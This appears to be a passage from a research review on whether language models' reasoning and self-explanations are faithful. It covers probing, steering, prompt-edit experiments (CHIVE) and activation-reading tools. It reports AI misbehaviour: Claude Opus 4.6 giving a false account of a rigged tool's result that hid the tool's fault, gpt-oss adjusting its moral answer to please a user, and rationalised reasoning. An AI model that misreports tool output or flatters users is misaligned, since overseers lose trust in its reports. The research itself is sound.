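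The probe may also detect a concept relevant to the task. A direction for "implausible" would predict the answer to a question about plausibility without being a decision to answer "no". Cox and colleagues largely accept this. They doubt that a model has a dedicated feature for "my answer is A", and argue that if a general concept is active on a particular question and is enough to reveal the answer, it can reasonably be called the pre-committed answer. They support this by listing the tokens that each direction most favours. Some of these tokens fit the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, but in the smallest Gemma model the list for implausible sports statements includes "marriage" and "schools" alongside "unlikely".

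They think the direction is meaningful, affects the answer and is available before the reasoning begins, but they take no position on whether steering changes a commitment the model had already made.

Probes placed in the middle of the reasoning may also pick up the word the model is about to write instead of the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer from the same activations, was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

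The result did not hold everywhere. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. The objection applies less directly to Cox and colleagues, whose probe reads the model's activations at a colon before the reasoning starts.

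### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues' method worked poorly on OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. *ChainSearch* (2026) makes the general point that a direction which predicts an answer well may not be the best one for changing it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different kind of decision, whether to call a software tool. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. For each model on each benchmark, a probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning with an AUC above 0.9. Steering with the same difference of means, at the highest strength, changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction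 of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it cannot play music. When steered towards using a tool, it still identifies the mismatch between the request and the tool, but then produces an argument that the right response is to set the volume to 100.

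Reasoning did not protect Qwen3-4B from steering. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards using a tool changed 62% of decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it did not. Perhaps reasoning gave the steering vector more text to act on, in which case the written argument helped to produce the decision it supported.

An early leaning that a probe can read may also change during the reasoning. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' tests, the probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end a little over 80% of the time. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's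 prediction switched.

In some tasks, a probe cannot reliably predict the model's answer until late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did no better than a classifier given only the text, with an AUC of at most 0.68. By the end, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

### Hard questions make the reasoning matter more

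Boppana and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on how hard the question is. They compared a probe with a second model that read only the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe and the second model both began near chance and improved together, as expected if DeepSeek-R1 is working out the answer as it writes.

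In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. They took questions the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations they classed as following the mistake to a wrong answer. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

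| Questions | Gemma 2 9B's normal accuracy | Gemma 2 9B followed the mistake | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed mistakes more often on the question sets that were harder for them. DeepSeek's model, which was trained to reason, followed few mistakes on any set and did not show the same steady rise with difficulty.

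The sets differ in the kind of mistake introduced as well as in difficulty. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false claims on the other two. To separate the two factors, they also changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and Gemma followed 64.5% of those mistakes, against 3.9% on GSM8K. This is their most extreme comparison. The same kind of edit led to wrong answers in only 18.9% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's logical expressions and 16.2% on its counting problems.

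Better evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the types of mistake stayed the same but the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Two annotators who checked a random sample found the same order across the three sets, but a smaller gap. They put the share at 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, where the automatic labels gave 44%.

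If a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the model may have settled the answer in advance, or it may have redone the calculation from the question. When answers to easy questions rarely change, this shows only that the corrupted step did not control them. A bad step in the reasoning is a more credible cause of an error on a problem near the limit of the model's ability than on one it can solve without written reasoning.

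### When the test changes what it measures

These text tests all assume that a model treats altered reasoning much as it treats its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed a digit in one of the steps and checked whether the next number changed to match, which it did 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

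When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely, it usually noticed the error. They sorted 60 continuations by hand and had a model sort all 3,072:

| What the model did | Paper's interpretation | By hand | By model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | Reasoning | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong sum | Reasoning | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | Justification | 10.0% | 15.7% |
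| Gave the right sum despite the error | Justification | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The third pattern looks most like rationalisation. The model was adding 252 and 175, but its text contained 500 where it should have added 100. It then wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which equals 427, the correct answer. The subtraction makes sense only if the model already had the answer or could work it out without the written steps. Corrections are more ambiguous because the model may have detected a bad sum or only a conflict with an answer it already had.

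Kang and colleagues then tested whether the alteration itself made the model stop relying on a step. Models use attention to draw information from earlier tokens. When the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unaltered problems, it followed the changed digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. With patterns recorded on other altered problems, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

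For that step, the model seems to have relied on the written numbers until someone changed them. An experimenter who changed the digit and saw the same answer would wrongly conclude that the step had never mattered. The finding comes from one model doing simple addition, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. But it suggests that Cox and colleagues' models may have used their reasoning even though most of their answers stayed the same without it.

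These experiments also describe how a model tends to behave over many questions. As Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, that does not settle whether a particular piece of reasoning is faithful. They propose tracing the computation behind each sentence and measuring how much the structure of that computation differs from the structure of the written argument. Their method outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. But the labels in those datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the scores measure agreement with those signs and not with a known cause.

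## A coding error traced by editing the prompt

Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, usually gives the wrong range when it explains one short JavaScript function. Karvonen and colleagues edited the prompt, counted how often the model still got the range wrong, and traced the error to two misleading names in the code. They also tested whether the model that made the error, or an outside model with or without tools that read activations, could predict the results of such experiments.

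### Two misleading names

A user had asked Gemma to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Multiplying it by 10 and rounding down with Math.floor gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and the function then adds 2. Gemma wrote that the function returns 2 to 9, which would be right if "max" were an upper limit that the result never reached.

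Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30:

effect = 26/30 − 1/30 = 25/30, or about 83 percentage points

The 95% range for this effect is about 62 to 92 points, so chance is not a realistic explanation. The edit is also unusually well controlled. Renaming a parameter doesn't change what the function computes, so the arithmetic was equally hard in both versions.

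The investigation included eight other edits:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Both parameters renamed: a, b | 3% | −83 |
| Both renamed: multiplier, offset | 10% | −77 |
| Both renamed: range, offset | 20% | −67 |
| Both renamed: upper, lower | 57% | −30 |
| Only "max" renamed: a, min | 17% | −70 |
| Only "min" renamed: max, offset | 7% | −80 |
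| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |
| Comment added that explains both parameters | 73% | −13 |
| Model told to look for bugs | 43% | −43 |

The error depends on both names together. With neutral names, Gemma was wrong 3% of the time. Keeping only "min" raised this to 17%, and keeping only "max" raised it to 7%. If the two effects simply added up, the original function would have produced about 20% errors, but it produced 87%. The error can't be divided between the two names, because renaming either one removed most of it. Renaming "max" alone lowered the error rate by 70 points and renaming "min" alone lowered it by 80, which adds up to far more than the original 87.

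The comment is the edit that many programmers would try first, because it tells the reader exactly what each parameter does. It barely helped.

### How CHIVE finds and tests causes

The investigation came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language models do most of the investigating. Its four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. For each case, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. An Opus agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and tries another edit, usually 10 to 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same question for every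 response, so the rates can be compared across edits. Finally, an independent judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations that average at least 8 over five such ratings for evaluation data.

An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, or about $0.90 with fewer edits and 10 responses per edit. The researchers ran 28,330 of the cheaper investigations for roughly $26,000. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both a model's answers and its explanations can vary between runs, so repeated sampling is worth paying for.

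Each investigation yields up to four claims, each predicting that a particular edit will change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues label each claim true or false using their cut-offs of 50 and 15 points. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigating agent thought each of those edits promising enough to try. Another agent then repeated the edits from a short description, and the researchers also removed the results that did not reproduce, about a tenth of the total. Of Gemma's 4,433 claims, 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing. These claims concern behaviours with fairly clear causes, which are probably easier to explain than a typical oddity in a model's output.

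The agent also writes a report that explains the behaviour, but the labels don't depend on it. Three problems with the report on the randomNum error show why. First, it lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful. Yet telling Gemma to look for bugs lowered the error rate by 43 points, which is more than expected if the idea were false but less than expected if it were true. Second, the report says Gemma identified the range correctly about 97% of the time with neutral names, but the fixed question counts a response that gives no range as free of the error. Third, the report describes Gemma tracing each step correctly and then contradicting itself in the summary, while a simplified version elsewhere in the paper says Gemma relied on the names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". These problems don't affect the measured fall from 26 errors to 1.

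In another case, CHIVE tested a reason that the model itself had written. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the explanation in its reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise overlooked the effect of position. Fame may still have played a part, and putting an obscure show first would test this.

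### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

If the parameter names cause Gemma's error, renaming them should prevent it. If the surrounding animation code causes it, showing Gemma only the function should prevent it. An explanation's ability to help people predict what a model will do when the input changes can therefore be a reason to trust it. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

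Chen, Zhong and colleagues first applied this test to free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find there.

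Chen and colleagues measured how often such expectations were right:

precision = correct predictions ÷ changed questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

Suppose an explanation applies to eight of ten new questions, and a reader who relies on it correctly predicts the model's answer to six of those eight. Its precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The other two questions don't affect precision, so a very narrow explanation can score well. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the variety of questions an explanation applies to.

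On yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, precision averaged about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards, so reasoning first had no clear advantage. When a model was made to explain the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally got right, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which confirms that the measure can detect an explanation unconnected to the model's behaviour.

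Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement among the raters can't account for this, since their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human ratings measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

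Predicting a model's answers is still an indirect test of whether an explanation is faithful. A reader might predict the answers correctly from a rule that happens to match the model's behaviour, even though the network produces them another way. A reader can also predict incorrectly from a faithful explanation if the model relies on an odd assumption. In Chen and colleagues' example, a model's explanation might be that omnivores can use chopsticks, yet it might answer that pigs can't because it doesn't classify pigs as omnivores.

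### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three tools that turn a model's activations into words. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, such as that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's error rate, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. With the transcript alone, Opus judged almost three-quarters of the Gemma claims correctly. In other runs, it could also query one of the tools up to five times.

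The researchers chose three tools because all of them had helped in earlier tests. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a given token. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of active features, each with a short label. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and includes two other predictors from outside Anthropic.

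| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also did not change with more queries, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

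The tools did influence the predictions. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and since xqc is one, the predictor concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. This was wrong, because changing the default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma had misread a fragment of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent optimisation. The descriptions were full of that idea, which led the predictor to conclude correctly that Gemma would misread the fragment the same way if shown it alone.

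In both cases the predictor had to infer a cause from descriptions that did not name one. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. They found the edited feature described as the cause for 3 of them (0.6%), and for 1.2% when they read every token instead of only those the predictor had selected. They found vaguer supporting clues for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims in which the edit had no effect, and these clues added almost nothing to what the transcript already revealed. Predictors also tended to read the output as a sign that an edit would not matter. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

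Such tools had helped in earlier tests, but those tests used models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. The quirk shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, so a tool can succeed by pointing out whatever doesn't belong. In an ordinary error, the cause is already part of the prompt. Any tool can report that Gemma represents "max" and "min", since both words are in the code, but it is harder to identify those words as the cause of the wrong range.

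Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the tools fail at this. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would also need access to the model's weights or to the circuits that connect its features. Or the information may be there, but current tools don't extract it, or predictors don't yet know how to use the tools well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

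It also leaves out some of the strongest methods, including steering and activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another. The predictors could read activations but not change anything, because editing the prompt would have run the experiment whose result they had to predict, and changing activations would have come close to it. The result therefore doesn't show that tools for looking inside models are useless for finding causes. The best possible score on this test is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

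Anyone with access to the model can run the edit, so they don't need a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as practice for harder cases that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. They also doubt that the difficulty lies in thinking of possible causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some behaviour and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the cause in at least 60% of attempts. The claims measure the harder step of choosing the right guess.

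### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Most attempts to train models to explain themselves have used planted hints, because the experimenters then know what caused the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the reasoning behind a first model's answer and predict what the first model would answer if the question changed. They rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, for instance by adding that a hint had changed the answer, and was then trained on the new version.

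In one example, a woman who had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and made clear that she thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her on the grounds that the matter was minor. After training, it reasoned that it would normally answer yes, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training made the model's reasoning disclose the user's influence, but did not make the model less sycophantic. The disclosure was accurate, because the model did answer yes when she gave no opinion.

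Hase and Potts report an improvement of 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 points on ordinary questions, where the changed version might ask about something different or swap "most" for "least". The two figures use different measures. The 2 points are accuracy. The 35 points are for the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints correctly cleared)

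If hints change 35% of answers, a reader who never suspects a hint will be right 65% of the time but have a G-mean of zero, so the G-mean leaves more room for a dramatic improvement than accuracy does. The gap is probably still real. On two of the four sets of ordinary questions, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning, and on MMLU there was no improvement. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. Even among hints, the training helped much less with those that argued against an option, raising the G-mean from 53% to 57%, than with those that argued for one, where it rose from 34% to 72%.

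Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models would learn something broader from CHIVE's more varied data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. Given one of its own transcripts and a proposed edit, each model had to answer yes or no: would the edit change what it had done?

They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Some hints were users' opinions about who was wrong in a personal dispute, and others were cues added to MMLU questions. The models had to judge whether removing the hint would change their answer. A perfect model would answer yes for every influential hint and no for the rest.

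| Model making the judgment | Opinions: yes when influential | Opinions: yes when not | MMLU: yes when influential | MMLU: yes when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
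| Opus 4.8, judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model said yes to almost everything and the large one to almost nothing. Training helped both, though the small model still wrongly identified more than half of the harmless MMLU cues as influential, and the large one still missed most of the influential hints. Both also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims from a different set of conversations, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. Earlier training of this kind had shown narrower transfer.

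On the new claims, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts from outside, and their AUCs were within 0.03 of its AUC on every set. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which is to beat an outsider's guess, the models had learned to predict themselves without showing any self-knowledge. The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from the unfiltered Gemma-style claims with vaguer causes, where both trained models beat Opus slightly, by at most 0.033 over the whole unfiltered set.

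A yes-or-no answer is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet suspect a cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations in the style of CHIVE's reports. When asked why it had given an answer, the large model got better at naming a hint as the cause only when the hint had mattered, going from 59% to 68% correct. The small model did not improve. It had learned to name hints as causes whether or not they had any effect.

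The researchers then gave these explanations to other models judging CHIVE's claims. Explanations written before training helped none of these readers, while those written after training helped the weakest but misled the strongest, including Opus 4.8. The trained models had learned to cite specific edits and their supposed effects, as a real investigation would, but these details were often wrong. A strong reader could already judge the claims fairly well from the transcript, so believing the explanations was more likely to make its judgments worse. A developer who looked only at the style of the explanations might well have concluded that the training had worked.

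### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have learned the patterns from training examples, as an outsider could. It may also have privileged access, meaning it uses information about its own workings that an outsider can't get from its text. To distinguish these explanations, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first is probably using information that wasn't in the examples.

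The questions were simple. A model might have to predict the second letter of its reply to a prompt, or whether the reply would be an even number, without writing out the reply or any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own replies better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable.

Later papers cite *Looking Inward* for different findings. Hase and Potts cite it as showing that a model can predict its own output better than another model can, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it for finding no privileged access with hints. The paper reports both results. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?"

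In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find an advantage with hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be.

| Study | What the models predicted | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
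| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of Llama 3.1 70B's replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 3.1 70B would give in | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B's answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Without training, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% of Li and colleagues' questions exactly right. It rarely predicted any change, so any access it had to its own workings was of little use until it was trained.

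Karvonen and colleagues ran the same comparison on CHIVE's claims with nearly the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. The self-trained model did no better in either direction. They aren't sure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be fragile and depend on the details of the test. Or a model may benefit from inside information only after it has learned its general habits, which takes far more data for the varied behaviours in CHIVE than for a single type of hint.

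Response length could be another reason. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its reply and then reading off the relevant feature. That might work for a single word or letter but not for a long text, and their models failed to predict details like the main character's name in a story they would write. Li and colleagues asked about a one-letter answer, while CHIVE's claims concern whole responses. This explanation would fit the two studies of Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't obviously account for why Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in.

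*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection. A model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data and built-in tendencies, not because it introspects. Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives this some support. They trained models to describe what kind of text activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Since the predecessor did just as well, the advantage over Qwen3-8B seems to come from having similar activations. A closely related model would be a fairer comparison in these tests.

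Other evidence comes from changing a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict itself. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it replied but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found something similar with hints. Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour when at least about 70% of its training labels agreed with that current behaviour. At 60% or below, they matched neither well. The models were evidently not just repeating what they had learned about their earlier behaviour. But neither study compared the model with an outsider that had seen the same changes, so both are weaker evidence of privileged access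 than the direct comparison.

### Explanations from models without special training

Most users will only see explanations from models without such training. Two studies led by Harry Mayne reach rather different conclusions about these explanations.

The favourable one is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the patient had heart disease, with an explanation. Other models then predicted the judgment on a second profile that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

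gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The maximum is below 100%, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For one Qwen model with a gain of 35.6%, the researchers put the maximum at 77.8%.

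To test for privileged access, they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families tested, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The predictors therefore benefited mostly from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer, which another model could write equally well.

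Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with a gain of 6%, and most on predicting diabetes, with a gain of 42.8%.

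Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from untrained explanations, and they suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ. A patient profile has perhaps ten features, so an explanation that mentions two of them narrows down the possible causes considerably. A strange reply in a long conversation has far more possible causes, and an explanation can easily miss the one that matters.

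The unfavourable result comes from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked seven models what would have changed their answers. For example, a model might judge that a 60-year-old man is at high risk of heart disease, then state that it would have judged the risk low if his blood pressure had been 110. The researchers checked such statements by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation. They used simple cases with two to four features and collected the model's answer to every combination, so they also knew the smallest change that would have altered the answer.

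When the models were free to suggest any change, the change nearly always worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. For example, when OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it often proposed the largest house the data allowed, with the most floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. That answer is correct but tells the user almost nothing about how o3 judges houses. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On questions about income, the share of suggestions that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time.

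In a check on one model, 91.4% of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so inconsistent answers were not the main reason for the failures. The reasoning models could measure the size of a change almost perfectly, so the arithmetic was not too hard for them. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found that it never tried to predict its own answer. It wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. When they told it to predict itself step by step, the share of its suggestions that worked rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

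The two studies are compatible because they test explanations at different levels of detail. A model's explanation can correctly identify blood pressure as a factor in its judgment, which a doctor could also have guessed. This can help a reader predict some of the model's answers, even if the explanation doesn't correctly identify the reading at which the judgment would change.

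## Faults in Claude Opus 4.6 traced inside the model

Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help a predictor judge which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had more to work with when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, because they had its training data and several ways of looking inside it. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), which reports the company's tests, describes three faults they investigated this way. The model misreported a tool's result, early versions answered English prompts in Russian, and in training it kept writing a number that its own working had shown to be wrong.

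### A correct number in a false report

An automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misrepresented a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model gave the result as 491 and did not mention the conflict.

Reporting 491 as the tool's result breached the model's instructions, even though 491 is the right answer. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the developer's instructions said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but told the model to report results accurately. The tool had returned 492. An accurate report would have given that number and added that the model's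 own calculation came to 491. Because the user couldn't see the output, the false report also hid that the tool was broken.

The model might have noticed the bad result and concealed it, or it might have worked out 491 while reading the problem and then repeated that number where the tool's result belonged. The researchers first found features related to bugs and deception inside the model, which seemed to favour concealment. To decide between the two explanations, they needed to know when those features became active and what had produced the number.

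### Turning an activation into words

One of their tools was a natural-language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study, and it works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one token, in these experiments about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with that activation inserted in place of a token. It writes a description, usually four or five short passages.
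3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

Training reduces this quantity:

reconstruction error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it, and *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the description. The bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in *h* and *R*(*z*). The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

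To judge how good the reconstruction is, the researchers compare it with simply guessing the average activation every time:

share of variation explained = 1 − reconstruction error ÷ average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²

In an invented example, an autoencoder rebuilds the activation (0.6, 0.8) as (0.8, 0.6), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that is the average error, and guessing the mean activation every time would give an average error of 0.4, the autoencoder explains 80% of the variation. The real autoencoders explained between 60% and 80%.

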